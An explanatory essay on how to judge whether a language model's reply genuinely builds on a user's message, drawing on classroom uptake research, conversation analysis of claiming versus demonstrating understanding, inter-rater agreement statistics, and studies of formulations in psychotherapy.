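# Measuring whether a language model takes up what its user said: conversation analysis, coding schemes and automated scores

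## What is conversational uptake, and what would it be for a reply to lack it?

Conversational uptake happens when a speaker builds on what the other person has just said. For example, a student offers a reason and the teacher asks about it, or a patient mentions a worry and the doctor responds with a remark that would make no sense without it. The term comes from classroom research, but in any conversation where one party is supposed to listen, a reply can seem attentive without building on what the other person said. Language models make this harder to notice because they reword a user's message fluently whether or not they build on it.

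A reply takes up a contribution when the reply, or the talk that follows, depends on what that contribution said. A bare restatement lacks uptake because it repeats or rewords the contribution without adding, selecting or changing anything that later talk relies on. Replies can also lack uptake in more obvious ways, such as by changing the subject.

The classroom sense of "uptake" goes back to work James Collins published in 1982. Nystrand and Gamoran (1990), in *Student Engagement*, credit Collins and describe uptake as a teacher working students' answers into the next questions. They observed eighth- and ninth-grade English lessons in the American Midwest, and their transcripts show exchanges with and without uptake. In one lesson on the *Odyssey*, the teacher asks what came of the quarrel between Agamemnon and Achilles. A student answers that Achilles is "not going to participate in the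 battle anymore". The teacher repeats the sentence word for word, which only confirms that the answer was right, then asks about Greek customs concerning prizes. Nystrand and Gamoran had the impression that the teacher was following a script and would have asked any class the same questions in the same order. In another class on the same book, a student suggests that Odysseus wants to "make friends and get food", and the teacher takes the next question from that answer, asking, "Why make friends?"

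A third transcript shows that restating a speaker's words can do more than repeat them. A boy called John has read out his summary of a chapter, and the teacher, who has been writing his points on the board, asks whether she got everything down. John brings up a character she left out, and the class goes on to discuss why that man resisted white help. The teacher had mostly restated John's words, but this changed the course of the discussion because he could check her version and add to it.

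Nystrand and Gamoran also found that students in the eighth-grade classes scored significantly higher on a literature test when their teachers used uptake and asked more "authentic" questions, meaning questions without an answer fixed in advance. The study compared existing classes, so the teachers who built on students' answers may also have been better in other ways.

Later work has used the term more broadly. In *Measuring Conversational Uptake*, Demszky, Liu and colleagues (2021) count acknowledging, repeating and reformulating as ways of building on a contribution, though they say some of these show more uptake than others. They say uptake serves to make two utterances cohere, demonstrate understanding, and share the floor by indicating that the other person's words matter. The teacher who echoed the answer about Achilles showed some uptake by this broad definition but none by the narrower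 one, which is needed to distinguish uptake from paraphrase.

The philosopher J. L. Austin used "uptake" in a different sense, to mean the hearer's recognition of which act a speaker is performing. *Uptake in action* (de Gaynesford, 2017) gives the example of a woman who calls out that a wolf is coming. Her audience thinks she is joking, so on Austin's account she has not managed to warn them. Austin's kind of uptake can occur without the conversational kind, as when a teacher recognises that a student has answered but makes no use of the answer.

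### One message and five replies

Suppose a student writes, "I revise every night but I keep forgetting the proofs. I think it's because I read them instead of doing them." The five possible replies below help clarify the distinctions.

- (A) "I see, that makes sense."
- (B) "It sounds like you revise nightly but the proofs don't stick because you only read them."
- (C) "So tonight, close the book and write one out."
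- (D) "When you write one from memory, which step goes first?"
- (E) A generic list of ten revision tips.

The message contains a complaint and a diagnosis, and a reply can build on the diagnosis. Some messages offer little to build on. Demszky and colleagues dropped student utterances of fewer than five words from their data because utterances like "yes" or "one-third" give a reply little to take up, and even expert raters found such cases hard to judge.

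C and D take up the diagnosis. C turns the idea that reading is the trouble into an instruction to close the book. D, if read as asking which step the student loses first, is an attempt to find where memory fails. A would fit after almost any explanation, and E would fit any student who mentioned revision. B is the hard case because it is plainly about this student and roughly accurate, but adds little to what the student already said.

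### What conversation analysis brings

Conversation analysis (CA) studies recorded natural talk turn by turn, working out what each turn does from how the participants themselves treat it. Harvey Sacks developed it in the 1960s and 1970s with Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson. *Conversation Analysis* (Hoey and Kendrick, 2018) explains that conversation analysts work almost exclusively from recordings of conversations that would have happened anyway, partly because people's intuitions about how they talk are often wrong. The student and the five replies don't meet that standard, so they are an illustration rather than data.

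A turn is one speaker's stretch of talk. It consists of one or more units, each recognisably complete in its context, and another speaker may start at the end of a unit. (In a typed chat, a turn is a message, and there are none of the pauses and overlaps that conversation analysts transcribe.) The next turn shows how its speaker understood the one before. Hoey and Kendrick give an example in which Clara asks two friends whether they have seen the American version of a British television comedy. Instead of answering yes or no, Amelia says it is awful, which shows that she took the question as an invitation to judge the programme. Clara's next turn, in which she agrees that the programme is bad, suggests that Amelia understood her correctly. An analyst can draw both conclusions from the talk itself, without guessing at anyone's thoughts.

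Some turns in a conversation call for a particular kind of next turn. A question calls for an answer, a greeting for a greeting, and an offer for an acceptance or refusal. Schegloff and Sacks, in *Opening up Closings*, named this pair of turns the adjacency pair. Its two utterances are side by side, come from different speakers and have a fixed order, and the first limits what can serve as the second. If the second does not come, people notice that it is missing.

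A lack of uptake is harder to notice than a missing answer. It is obvious when a question goes unanswered, but the student's message isn't phrased as a question, and "I see, that makes sense" is a polite response to it. Even if the student had asked outright how to stop forgetting proofs, the ten tips would count as an answer. The pair structure determines what type of turn is due, but a reply can be of that type without using anything in the message.

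### Dependence, understanding, advance

Someone measuring uptake might be looking for any of three properties in a reply, which often occur together but don't have to. The reply may depend on the message, so that a different message would have called for a different reply. It may show a correct understanding of the message. It may also move the conversation forward by giving the other person something new to accept, refuse, answer or act on.

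| Reply | Depends on the message | Shows correct understanding | Advances the talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "I see, that makes sense" | Hardly | Claims it without demonstrating it | No |
| B. Restates the message | Yes | In part | Not by itself |
| C. "Close the book and write one out" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D. "Which step goes first?" | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| E. Ten revision tips | On the topic only | No | Possibly, by luck |

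Dependence is the easiest of the three to check. If the student had blamed tiredness instead of reading, replies A and E could stay the same, but C would miss the point and B would need new words. The test's weakness is that it doesn't distinguish B from C.

A reply can also depend on the message without showing any understanding of it. A sixth reply, "Then read each proof twice," would pick up both the proofs and the reading and give the student something to do, but it would prescribe more of what the student has just named as the cause. D has a milder fault of the same kind, because it assumes that the student sometimes writes proofs from memory, when the message suggests that the student does not. E may help the student without reflecting any understanding of the message, if tip seven happens to be "test yourself".

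Published definitions and measures of uptake emphasize different properties. Nystrand and Gamoran's definition is closest to advance because it stresses the next question. Demszky and colleagues asked raters to judge how far a teacher demonstrates following "what the student is saying or trying to say", which is closer to understanding. The score they computed from text measures dependence. A high score on one of these properties does not necessarily mean a high score on the others.

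B is hard to judge because it does well on dependence and passably on understanding. It keeps the causal link between reading and forgetting, which a careless paraphrase would lose. But it drops "instead of doing them", the half of the diagnosis that points to a remedy, and it drops "I think", which turns the student's guess into a fact. Neither omission is a gross misreading, but even a very simple program can produce a reply of this sort. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by finding keywords in what the user typed, swapping "my" for "your", and returning the sentence. Its replies could pass for listening even though ELIZA had no representation of what a proof is or why doing one differs from reading one.

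A modern language model can do far more with the message than ELIZA could, so the history does not prove that B is empty when a model writes it, only that B's wording is weak evidence either way. The student's next message may be better evidence. If the student writes "yes" and waits, the conversation has not advanced. If the student writes "well, I do copy them out sometimes", B has drawn out a correction, much as the teacher's notes on the board did with John, and any advice that follows can build on it. A coder who sees only the message and the reply has to guess whether B merely restated the message or helped the conversation advance.

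### How researchers report agreement

Coders guess differently, so studies of uptake report how well their coders agree. Two statistics are very common, and the five replies can illustrate both.

Suppose two coders sort the replies into "uptake" and "no uptake". The first accepts only C and D. The second accepts B as well. They agree on four replies out of five, or 0.80. Some agreement would arise by luck, however. The first coder uses the label "uptake" for two replies in five and the second for three in five. If they handed out labels at random at those rates, both would say "uptake" with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and both would say "no uptake" with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which makes 0.48 in all. Cohen's kappa expresses how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders filled:

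κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) ≈ 0.62

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Correcting for chance lowers the score most when one label is rare. If two coders each say "no uptake" nine times in ten, they would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so raw agreement of 82% would give a kappa of zero.

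Rank correlation ignores where each coder draws the line and compares only the order. Say the first coder ranks the replies from least to most uptake as E, A, B, D, C, and the second as A, E, B, D, C. They differ by one place on A and one place on E. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, squares these differences (*d*), adds them up, and scales the total by the number of items (*n*):

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.90

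A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. This short formula assumes no tied ranks. The two coders disagree about whether B deserves the label, which lowers kappa, but both rank B in the middle, so their disagreement doesn't affect the rank correlation.

Real ratings show the same gap. Demszky and colleagues had three trained raters judge each of 2,246 classroom exchanges as low, mid or high in uptake. Agreement was 0.474 by rank correlation and 0.286 by Fleiss's kappa, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa that allows more than two raters. Fleiss's kappa treats "low" against "mid" as just as large a disagreement as "low" against "high", whereas a rank correlation gives credit for near misses. Their correlation also compared each rater with the average of the other two, which evens out some individual quirks. Even the higher figure is modest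 for raters who had experience of teaching and classroom observation and had completed several pilot rounds, though Demszky and colleagues found it comparable to the agreement obtained with established classroom observation schemes.

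## What counts as evidence that a listener has understood?

The student who keeps forgetting proofs has only the reply to judge whether the listener, a person or a program, has understood. People in conversation also have only replies to go on, but they don't have to quiz each other after every sentence because each reply shows how the person replying interpreted the previous turn.

*A simplest systematics for the organization of turn-taking for conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974) calls this a "proof procedure" and describes it as a by-product of turn-taking. People display their understanding primarily for each other, but an analyst with a recording can use the display too. This gives the study of conversation an advantage over the study of literary texts.

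Clark and Schaefer's *Contributing to Discourse* (1989) gives an example from British conversations that researchers taped in secret. One man asks another how much Norman gets off. The second man says "pardon", hears the question again and answers, "oh, only Friday and Monday". He has evidently taken "get off" to mean time away from work. If he had said "about six hundred pounds a month", the first man would have seen the misunderstanding and could have corrected it. The first man accepts the answer, and only then can either of them treat the question as understood.

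The procedure can't detect a misunderstanding that the first speaker fails to notice or lets pass out of politeness, because the transcript will look the same as if there had been none. Conversation analysts can accept this limitation because they study understanding as something people do together. Schegloff, in *Conversation Analysis and Socially Shared Cognition*, traces the idea to the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who studied the practices by which people show, confirm and revise what they take each other to know, and rejected the picture of shared knowledge as identical contents in separate computer memories. An analyst can likewise study a language model's replies without first settling what goes on inside the program.

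### Claiming and demonstrating

In one of his lectures, Sacks invented an exchange in which A asks where B is staying and B answers, "Pacific Palisades", the name of a neighbourhood in Los Angeles. A might then say "oh at the west side of town" or "oh Pacific Palisades". Sacks held that A demonstrates understanding with the first reply and only claims it with the second, as Mondada explains in *Understanding as an embodied, situated and sequential achievement in interaction* (2011). Someone who has never heard of the place can repeat its name after hearing it, but to say "the west side of town", A has to connect the name with a location that B did not mention.

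Mondada adds a third possibility, "oh in the center of town". This is wrong, but B learns more from it than from the repetition, because B can see what A has misunderstood and correct it. A demonstration in Sacks's sense therefore has to commit the listener to a particular understanding that the other person can check, but that understanding doesn't have to be correct.

In *An Empirical Model of Acknowledgment for Spoken-Language Systems*, Novick and Sutton studied recorded calls from 21 people who phoned a mock navigation service for driving directions, with a human operator playing the part of the machine. In one call, the operator told the caller to go north on Speer Boulevard. The caller said "Okay", then asked whether that meant going right, and the operator replied that it would be a left. The "okay" gave no sign of the misunderstanding, which emerged only when the caller asked about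 going right. Novick and Sutton warn that a speaker who hears "okay" cannot assume the listener has understood as intended.

Whether a listener claims or demonstrates understanding also affects what happens next. Ingram and Andrews, in *Claims and demonstrations of understanding in whole class interactions*, analysed 39 mathematics lessons in English secondary schools. The lesson moved on when students only claimed to understand, but when they demonstrated an understanding, the teacher responded to its content. One student explained "isosceles" by describing two lines as perpendicular, and the teacher asked what the student meant by that word. A "yes" to "do you understand?" would have hidden the confusion. Teachers went on without waiting for an answer in just over 40% of their checks on understanding, and the lesson then continued as it did after a "yes".

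### Understanding shown in passing

Schegloff observed, in a passage that Mondada quotes, that people mostly show understanding "en passant", while agreeing, answering or requesting something. In one of Clark and Schaefer's examples, a speaker asks how far it is from Huddersfield to Coventry, and the other answers that it is about a hundred miles. Clark and Schaefer find three pieces of evidence of understanding in this answer. The second speaker has not asked for clarification, has recognised a question, and has taken it to be about distance.

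"Uh huh" seems to be much weaker evidence of understanding. Schegloff argues in *Discourse as interactional achievement* that, out of context, it at best claims attention or understanding. In context it can show more. During a long story, the listener could start a full turn at the end of each sentence. A listener who says only "uh huh" there leaves the turn with the storyteller, and so displays a specific understanding that the story is still under way. Schegloff calls this use of "uh huh" a continuer. The listener also passes up a chance to start a repair, which is an attempt to deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. Clark and Brennan (1991) report in *Grounding in Communication* that this implies the listener thinks the talk so far has been clear.

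A listener can even use a continuer by mistake, when the speaker has already finished. In an example from Schegloff, a caller to a radio phone-in tells a long story about a judge who declared a contract void, and the host says "Mhhm" as if there were more to come. The caller then has to explain that the case might help a woman who rang earlier. With "Mhhm", the host claimed to understand the story but said nothing about the judge or the contract that could have been wrong.

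Typed chat changes both parts of this. The student's message arrives whole, so the listener doesn't need continuers to keep it going. The missed chance to start a repair is also weaker evidence to the student, because it indicates understanding only if a listener who was lost would have asked for help. A program that answers everything and never asks would pass up the chance whether or not it had understood.

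### Five kinds of evidence

Clark and Schaefer approach understanding through grounding, the joint work of establishing that something said has been understood well enough. In their model one person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of understanding. They list five kinds of evidence, which they grade "roughly" from weakest to strongest:

1. Continued attention: the listener keeps attending and shows no sign of trouble.
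2. Relevant next contribution: the listener starts on what should come next, such as the answer to a question.
3. Acknowledgement: the listener nods or says something like "uh huh" or "yeah".
4. Demonstration: the listener shows all or part of what he or she took the speaker to mean, for instance with a paraphrase.
5. Display: the listener repeats all or part of the utterance word for word.

How much evidence people need depends on what they are doing. Under the grounding criterion, as Clark and Brennan state it, speaker and listener must mutually believe that the listener has understood what the speaker meant "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". They cannot aim for certainty, because no number of acknowledgements can guarantee perfect mutual belief over an unreliable channel, according to proofs Traum cites in *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems*. A nod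 may be enough during gossip, but callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number they were given more than 70% of the time. Speaker and listener may also set different standards. Clark and Brennan imagine a father who keeps testing whether his five-year-old has understood an instruction long after the boy is satisfied that he has.

Sacks's two replies rank in the opposite order on this list. He thought the repetition, "Oh Pacific Palisades", was the equivocal one, but here it is a display, the strongest kind of evidence. "At the west side of town" is a demonstration, one step below.

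Much of the conflict disappears once we specify what the evidence should show. Clark and Schaefer say that a verbatim repetition shows what the listener heard, while a paraphrase shows what the listener understood the speaker to mean. With a telephone number, hearing the digits correctly is nearly all there is to understand, so repeating them is the best check. When people need to be sure which person or object they are talking about, they often do what Sacks's A does. In one of Clark and Brennan's examples, a speaker mentions a young gentleman from the park, and the listener asks whether the speaker means Joe Wright.

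Re-describing can hide a mishearing that repeating would expose. If A had misheard the name as "Brentwood", another neighbourhood on the west side of Los Angeles, A could still have said "oh at the west side of town", and B would not have noticed the error. In typed chat, the model receives the exact words, so there is little mishearing to expose. A model that repeats a detail from a long message may show that it has not overlooked the detail, but this falls well short of showing that it understood what the detail meant.

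### Objections to a fixed order

Traum, who designs computer systems that hold dialogues, sees little evidence for Clark and Schaefer's ranking of evidence by strength. He argues that demonstration is usually stronger than display because it shows some understanding as well as perception. He adds that people repeat things for reasons besides showing understanding. In one study he cites, redundant utterances made up for limited memory and improved performance on a task.

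Traum's larger objection is to the relevant next contribution, because a listener who carries on may have understood or may be oblivious. He proposes asking whether the contribution would have been just as relevant without the earlier utterance. "Only Friday and Monday" would make no sense without the question about Norman, so it is strong evidence that the listener understood. A remark that would have fitted anyway is weak evidence, because it shows only that the listener didn't object. The strength of a relevant next turn therefore varies from case to case, which helps to explain why Clark and Brennan can call it "ordinarily an excellent piece of positive evidence" when Clark's earlier list puts it second from the bottom.

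Traum's test resembles the earlier check for dependence, but it is easier to pass because it removes the student's message instead of changing it. B passes both tests. "I see, that makes sense" passes Traum's test because it would sound odd if the student had said nothing, even though it hardly depends on what the student said.

Acknowledgements also differ in how strongly they claim understanding. Koole and Gosen (2024), in *Scopes of recipiency*, note that "yes of course" makes a stronger claim than "hmhm", though they say researchers have done little work on such differences. Their study of Dutch explanations examines how much of the preceding talk a response covers. In one recording, a father nods while his daughter explains a card in a game, and when she has finished he says "okay" and sums up the rule. His nods respond to the latest part of her explanation, while the "okay" and the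 formulation (a turn that sums up the talk so far) respond to all of it. A summary can therefore tell the speaker that the listener thinks the explanation is complete, regardless of how much understanding it demonstrates.

Traum dropped the grading of evidence in his own coding scheme and labelled every kind "acknowledge". He concedes that treating an utterance as either grounded or not is an oversimplification, but he preferred the simpler scheme because there was no good account of degrees of grounding.

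### When the listener can reword anything

Sacks's example assumes a human listener, who would find it hard to re-describe a place without knowing where it is. A reply is evidence of understanding to the extent that a listener who understood is more likely to give it than one who did not. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the people who know Pacific Palisades would mention its location, and that one in twenty of those who don't would guess it correctly. Mentioning the correct location then multiplies the odds that A knows the place by 0.5 / 0.05 = 10. If three in ten people from either group would repeat the name, a repetition leaves the odds unchanged (0.3 / 0.3 = 1).

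A language model can reword almost any message, so its rewordings may be no better evidence of understanding than repetitions. Suppose the student had written, "I keep forgetting the glims. I think it's because I read them instead of doing them." A listener with no idea what a glim is could still use English grammar and a few synonyms to reply that the glims don't stick because the student only reads them.

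Clark and Brennan argue that people try to minimize their joint effort in conversation. When a person takes the trouble to paraphrase, the other person can suspect a reason, such as doubt about a particular point. A model can paraphrase with almost no effort, and if it opens every reply with a paraphrase, the user can't infer that a particular message needed checking.

But "at the west side of town" is more than a rewording in this sense, because no synonym or rule of grammar leads from "Pacific Palisades" to a part of Los Angeles. If the name were made up, a listener could only guess the location. A model that gives the right location is drawing on knowledge that was not in the message, just as a person would be. Reply C also draws on something the message did not spell out, since to tell the student to close the book and write a proof out, the listener has to connect "doing" a proof with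 producing it unaided.

A sceptic could answer that the model has merely picked up an association, since the name and the phrase "west side" occur together in many texts. This may not matter to the conversation, because B can still accept or correct the description. The objection matters more for what B can expect next. A person who knows that Pacific Palisades is on the west side can probably also say roughly how to get there, because people tend to learn such things together. A model may know one without the other, so one correct re-description from a model is weaker evidence that the next will be correct.

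Sacks's test therefore still applies, but in a narrower form. New wording alone shows little when the listener is a model. A reply is still evidence of understanding if it adds something that the message did not supply and that the user could recognise as wrong. The addition can be a new fact or a choice between possible meanings. For example, the student's "doing them" could mean copying proofs out, writing them from memory or using them to solve problems. A reply such as "So you never write them from memory?" would commit the listener to one of these readings and let the student correct it.

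### Where reply B falls

B tells the student, "It sounds like you revise nightly but the proofs don't stick because you only read them." This reply is closer to "oh Pacific Palisades" than to "at the west side of town" by Sacks's test, because replacing "every night" with "nightly" and "forgetting" with "don't stick" requires little more than knowing English.

Ingram and Andrews apply Sacks's distinction more generously. Their example of a teacher demonstrating understanding is a rewording much like B. A student says that the bars in a histogram can be wider, and the teacher agrees that a histogram can have "different width" bars. But the teacher's version is more exact than the student's, while B is less exact than the original because it leaves out "instead of doing them".

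B is a paraphrase, so on Clark and Schaefer's list it counts as a demonstration, the second-strongest kind of evidence. C looks like a relevant next contribution, which, if the list is taken literally, ranks below B and even below "I see, that makes sense". But Clark and Schaefer allow one turn to give several kinds of evidence at once, so a coder could also count C as a demonstration. B and "I see" would both fall under Traum's single heading.

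Under the grounding criterion, whether B is sufficient evidence of understanding depends on what the student wants. B may be sufficient for a student who wants to know that the listener has registered the complaint. But a student who wants a remedy needs evidence that the listener has grasped that "doing" the proofs is what's missing, and B doesn't provide it.

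## When does summing up someone's words move the conversation on?

Conversation analysts would call reply B a formulation, a turn in which a speaker says what the talk so far amounts to. They have recorded many formulations, mostly in interviews and psychotherapy, and unlike the invented reply, the recordings show what the other person did next.

The term "formulation" first had a wider meaning. In 1970 Garfinkel and Sacks observed that people sometimes stop to describe their own conversation. Zinken and Küttner, in *Offering an Interpretation of Prior Talk in Everyday Interaction*, quote the passage, which covers explaining a conversation, translating it, summarising it and remarking on "its departure from rules". "You keep changing the subject" would therefore count as a formulation. In 1979 John Heritage and D. R. Watson narrowed the term to one speaker's version of what another has said.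 A gist formulation summarises the other person's words, and an upshot formulation draws out an implication. Antaki, Barnes and Leudar (2005), in *Diagnostic formulations in psychotherapy*, suspect that the wider meaning fell out of use partly because people seldom describe the state of their conversation.

Heritage and Watson argue that a formulation preserves part of what the other person said, deletes the rest and transforms what it keeps. Kurhila and Radice (2023), in *Formulation*, illustrate this with an interview from Heritage and Watson's data. A "Slimmer of the Year" describes a shell that protected her, looking "a matronly fifty" at college, and a weekend alone when she almost jumped in the river. The interviewer says that she was prepared to commit suicide because she was "a big fatty". This summary preserves the river episode, deletes most of the story, and states bluntly what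 she had only hinted at. She says "Yes, because I" and carries on with her story.

Her "yes" is the kind of answer a formulation calls for. A formulation and its response form an adjacency pair, in which the first speaker is expected to confirm or deny the second speaker's version. The pair has a "preference" for agreement, which in conversation analysis means that the turn is built to receive agreement, whatever the speakers themselves want. People therefore tend to agree quickly and to delay or explain a disagreement.

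The distinction between gist and upshot is less clear in practice than in the definitions. Antaki and colleagues complain that later researchers have blurred it, but they sometimes blur it themselves, calling the same turn an upshot formulation and, a few sentences later, a gist formulation. They also found that therapists used both types in much the same way, so a coder who labels a reply "gist" or "upshot" still has to determine what the reply did.

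### A formulation resisted and a formulation accepted

One of Heritage and Watson's extracts, which Antaki and colleagues reprint, comes from an interview about trade unions. The interviewer asks whether the interviewee would take similar action again, and the interviewee replies that "we have never hesitated so far" to act against abuses of freedom. The interviewer concludes that there might be "another occasion on which you will use the law against unions".

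This upshot keeps the willingness to act, but it deletes the condition about freedom and names unions as the target. The interviewee answers, "Not necessarily against unions", and says the law would apply to any body that had become too powerful and was abusing its responsibilities, and that if this turned out to be a union, "so be it". With this answer, the interviewee restores the deleted condition and broadens the target again. The interviewee barely disputes the implication, conceding that there could be another such occasion, but resists the suggestion of a campaign against unions.

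The second extract comes from a therapist's first session with a client who has visions. The therapist asks whether things are better at the client's parents' home. The client says he has fewer visions there because he has more people to talk to and more to do. The therapist says, "so that happens most when you're on your own", and when the client has nothing to do. After 1.2 seconds the client says "yeh".

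The client had described a house with company in it, and the therapist's version, though it looks like a simple reversal of that answer, describes a person alone. Antaki and colleagues argue that this change brings out the individual, mental side of the problem, and so prepares for a therapy directed at the individual mind. The therapist also goes a little further than the client by saying "most", which turns a comparison between two places into a general rule.

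Antaki and colleagues take the pause and the short answer as signs that the client saw a difference between the two versions, and perhaps accepted the therapist's version reluctantly. The pause is weak evidence, because in the transcript he also waited 1.2 seconds before his previous answer, which was full and cooperative. The single "yeh" is stronger evidence, but he could equally have said it because he thought the therapist had stated the obvious.

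The interviewee's resistance is much more informative than the client's agreement, partly because agreeing is easier. If clients agreed with nine in ten accurate summaries and seven in ten slanted ones (invented rates), a "yes" would multiply the odds that a summary was accurate by only 0.9 / 0.7 ≈ 1.3, while a "no" would multiply the odds that it was slanted by 0.3 / 0.1 = 3. A "yes" will be weak evidence wherever people readily agree with slightly wrong summaries.

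### Four questions to ask of a summary

The two extracts suggest four questions about a summary: what it deleted, what it added, whether the first speaker had room to confirm or reject it, and what both speakers did next.

Every formulation deletes something, so an analyst learns little from a deletion alone. A deletion matters when the first speaker puts the missing part back, as the interviewee did. Additions need closer reading because the word "so" can present a new idea as if it followed from the old one. Antaki and colleagues say that the format of a paraphrase, or of a natural implication, "masks the non-neutrality of the therapist's description".

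A summary leaves the other person room to respond if the speaker then stops and waits, as the therapist did in the second extract. A chat model can sum up the user's message and go straight on to advice in the same reply. The user can still object, but only after getting advice that depends on the summary being right.

Even a clear "no" needs interpreting, because the first speaker chooses which part of the formulation to answer. In another session that Antaki and colleagues analysed, the therapist needed to know whether a court had sent the client to the psychiatric ward. She tactfully asked whether he had ended up there because he hit the person who took him to court. He said no, that was a different man. He had corrected a detail that did not matter to her without saying whether a court had sent him to the ward. At the end of the session she asked him outright.

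Later talk can be better evidence of uptake than the immediate answer. Zinken and Küttner describe a board game in which Anna stops bringing her own pieces home. When two other players question her moves, she explains that she wants to capture one of Oskar's pieces. Torsten sums this up as going on a hunt. Anna agrees emphatically and uses the word "hunt" herself, and when Torsten later captures a piece, Oskar says that Torsten is now on the hunt. Anna had not used the word before Torsten did, but it fitted her explanation well enough for her to adopt it and the group to keep using it. This is uptake in the full sense, because the summary depended on what Anna said and later talk depended on the summary.

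Reply B ("It sounds like you revise nightly but the proofs don't stick because you only read them") drops the student's "instead of doing them" and adds "only", which makes the diagnosis more absolute. The student can respond to it, because "it sounds like" presents the sentence as the listener's version and the reply ends there. But if the student says "yes" and the next reply recommends writing proofs out, that advice is based on the student's original message and would make just as much sense without B and the "yes".

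Reply C ("So tonight, close the book and write one out") opens with "so", like both upshots above, but it is an instruction. It calls for the student to comply or refuse, rather than to confirm anything. C deletes the complaint about forgetting, keeps the contrast between reading and doing, and adds a time, a closed book and a single proof. Later talk is likely to depend on these additions, for instance if the student reports getting stuck halfway.

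C's weakness is that it gives the student little room to correct it. A refusal could mean that C rests on a misreading of "doing them", or that the student is too tired tonight. "So you never write them from memory?" would be an upshot formulation of the same idea, which the student could correct before any advice depends on it. But it takes an extra exchange, and a student who meant exactly that may find it slow. The question is better for checking, though C is better in what it adds and what can follow. Neither the definition of uptake nor the research on formulations requires checking.

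### Restatements that do real work

Several of the recorded cases show that a coder can't count repetition as empty and new wording as uptake.

In one session, a client has written down, as homework, a hallucination in which the carpet turned into snakes and the ceiling closed in. The therapist reads the entry back almost word for word and asks whether the client also felt the snakes on the body. The client says yes. The therapist says that there is "a touch element" as well, the client says yes again, and the therapist asks when it happened. Reading the entry back added no information, but it settled which entry they were discussing and made clear what the question referred to. The phrase "a touch element" added little to what the client had just confirmed, though it put the detail in a form a clinician could record.

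A summary can also close a topic. Another client gives a long account of her trouble sleeping and the conflicting advice she has had about when to take her medication. Her therapist is practising cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which therapist and client begin by agreeing a list of problems. The therapist proposes "no bedtime routine" as one problem and "sleep generally" as another, and asks whether it would be fair to write that down. This summary leaves out the medication and the disagreement between the people treating her. It adds almost no content, but it gives them an item for the list they will work from later, and the client can object before it is written down.

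*Reformulating and Mirroring in Psychotherapy* (Knol, Huiskes and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a therapist withdrawing an earlier mistake through a restatement. The therapist suggests that the patient "cuts himself off" in company. The patient says it is more that he distances himself from other people's stupidity. The therapist replies that this is different from cutting yourself off, and the patient says "yes yes yes" before the sentence is over. The therapist has only repeated the patient's objection, but this drops the term the patient disliked.

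Knol and colleagues collected 200 excerpts from eight courses of therapy for depression in Flanders. In 147 of them, the therapist reworded what the patient had said, and in 45 the therapist repeated part of it. Repetition worked mainly as an indirect request to say more, whereas summaries beginning with words like "so" tended to move a topic towards its close. In one excerpt, the therapist says "and you say insight" and stops. After nearly four seconds, the patient begins to explain what she meant by the word. But when another therapist repeated the word "pity", the patient talked over it and continued her train of thought.

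Summing up can therefore move a conversation on in two ways, by developing a topic or by finishing with it. B seems to invite a "yes" and an end to the topic. If the listener had said only "Instead of doing them?", the student might well have explained what "doing" a proof would involve. That question only repeats four of the student's own words, but it picks out the half of the diagnosis that B left out, and the student's explanation would depend on that choice. Repeating a few well-chosen words may therefore show more uptake than rewording the whole message.

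### Summaries that advance the talk by changing what was said

A summary can also move the conversation a long way but misrepresent the person it summarises. Davis (1986), in *The process of problem (re)formulation in psychotherapy*, traced how a therapist's formulations turned a woman's difficulties with her situation as a full-time housewife and mother into "a typical 'therapy problem'". Feminist critics had objected that psychotherapy strips such troubles of their social significance and treats them as the client's personal shortcomings, and Davis set out to find how this happens turn by turn. She concluded that the therapist had to do considerable conversational work to produce the new version of the problem.

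Antaki and colleagues give an example of what Davis called reformulation. A client says that he wants more freedom, and when the therapist asks what for, he mentions sailing, walking and meeting people. The therapist replies that the client is "saying" he would like to spend his days on activities he loves, once he has sorted out his life. The client has not said that his life needs sorting out first, but after half a second he quietly says "yes".

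A therapist can introduce a cause in the same way, as happened with the client who had no theory about the snakes. The client's diary recorded an argument with Dad, some stress, a headache and then a vision. Asked why the visions happen, the client said, "Ah don't know". The therapist recalled a theory that links hallucinations to stress, then asked whether the client was saying that the argument with Dad was the cause. The client said, "I would think so". The client had supplied the order of events, but the therapist suggested the cause and presented it as something the client was saying. The suggestion may well have been right, and it gave them something to work on, but quoting it later as the client's own explanation would be a mistake.

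Therapists have good reason to transform what clients say, because people come to therapy for another way of seeing their troubles and a summary that changed nothing would not offer one. But this doesn't show that the new version took up what the client said. One test is how far that version depends on the client's account. If clients with very different troubles would all have ended up with much the same "therapy problem", the formulation reflects the therapy more than the client. The talk can still advance, because the client has a new proposal to answer, even if what the client said made little difference to its direction.

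Such tendentious formulations are summaries slanted towards a purpose that the first speaker may not share. The sociologist Paul Drew's explanation of where they occur, as Antaki and colleagues report it, is that people in ordinary conversation normally have little to gain from slanting each other's words, whereas people doing institutional business often have something to gain. A negotiator in an industrial dispute describes the other side's proposals in a way that helps his or her own side. A radio host has to turn a caller's remarks into something topical that a broadcast audience will find worth discussing.

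The use of formulations also varies with the type of interview. Hak and de Boer found no formulations in the investigative questioning typical of medical interviews. Psychiatrists used them to explore patients' experiences without stating their own professional assessment. In psychotherapy, formulations were the interviewer's main device.

Zinken and Küttner dispute Drew's further suggestion that formulations might be more or less absent from everyday talk. In ten hours of informal German conversation, they found 170 turns in which one speaker offered an interpretation of what another had said. About 28 summarised the earlier talk and about 30 elaborated on it. Very few used an explicit phrase ("you mean" appeared in only four), so a researcher looking for "so what you're saying is" would have missed nearly all of them. Only about 14 of the 170 challenged the other speaker. Everyday formulations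 thus seem to be common, contrary to Drew's suggestion, but mostly cooperative. These findings don't contradict his explanation of the slanted ones.

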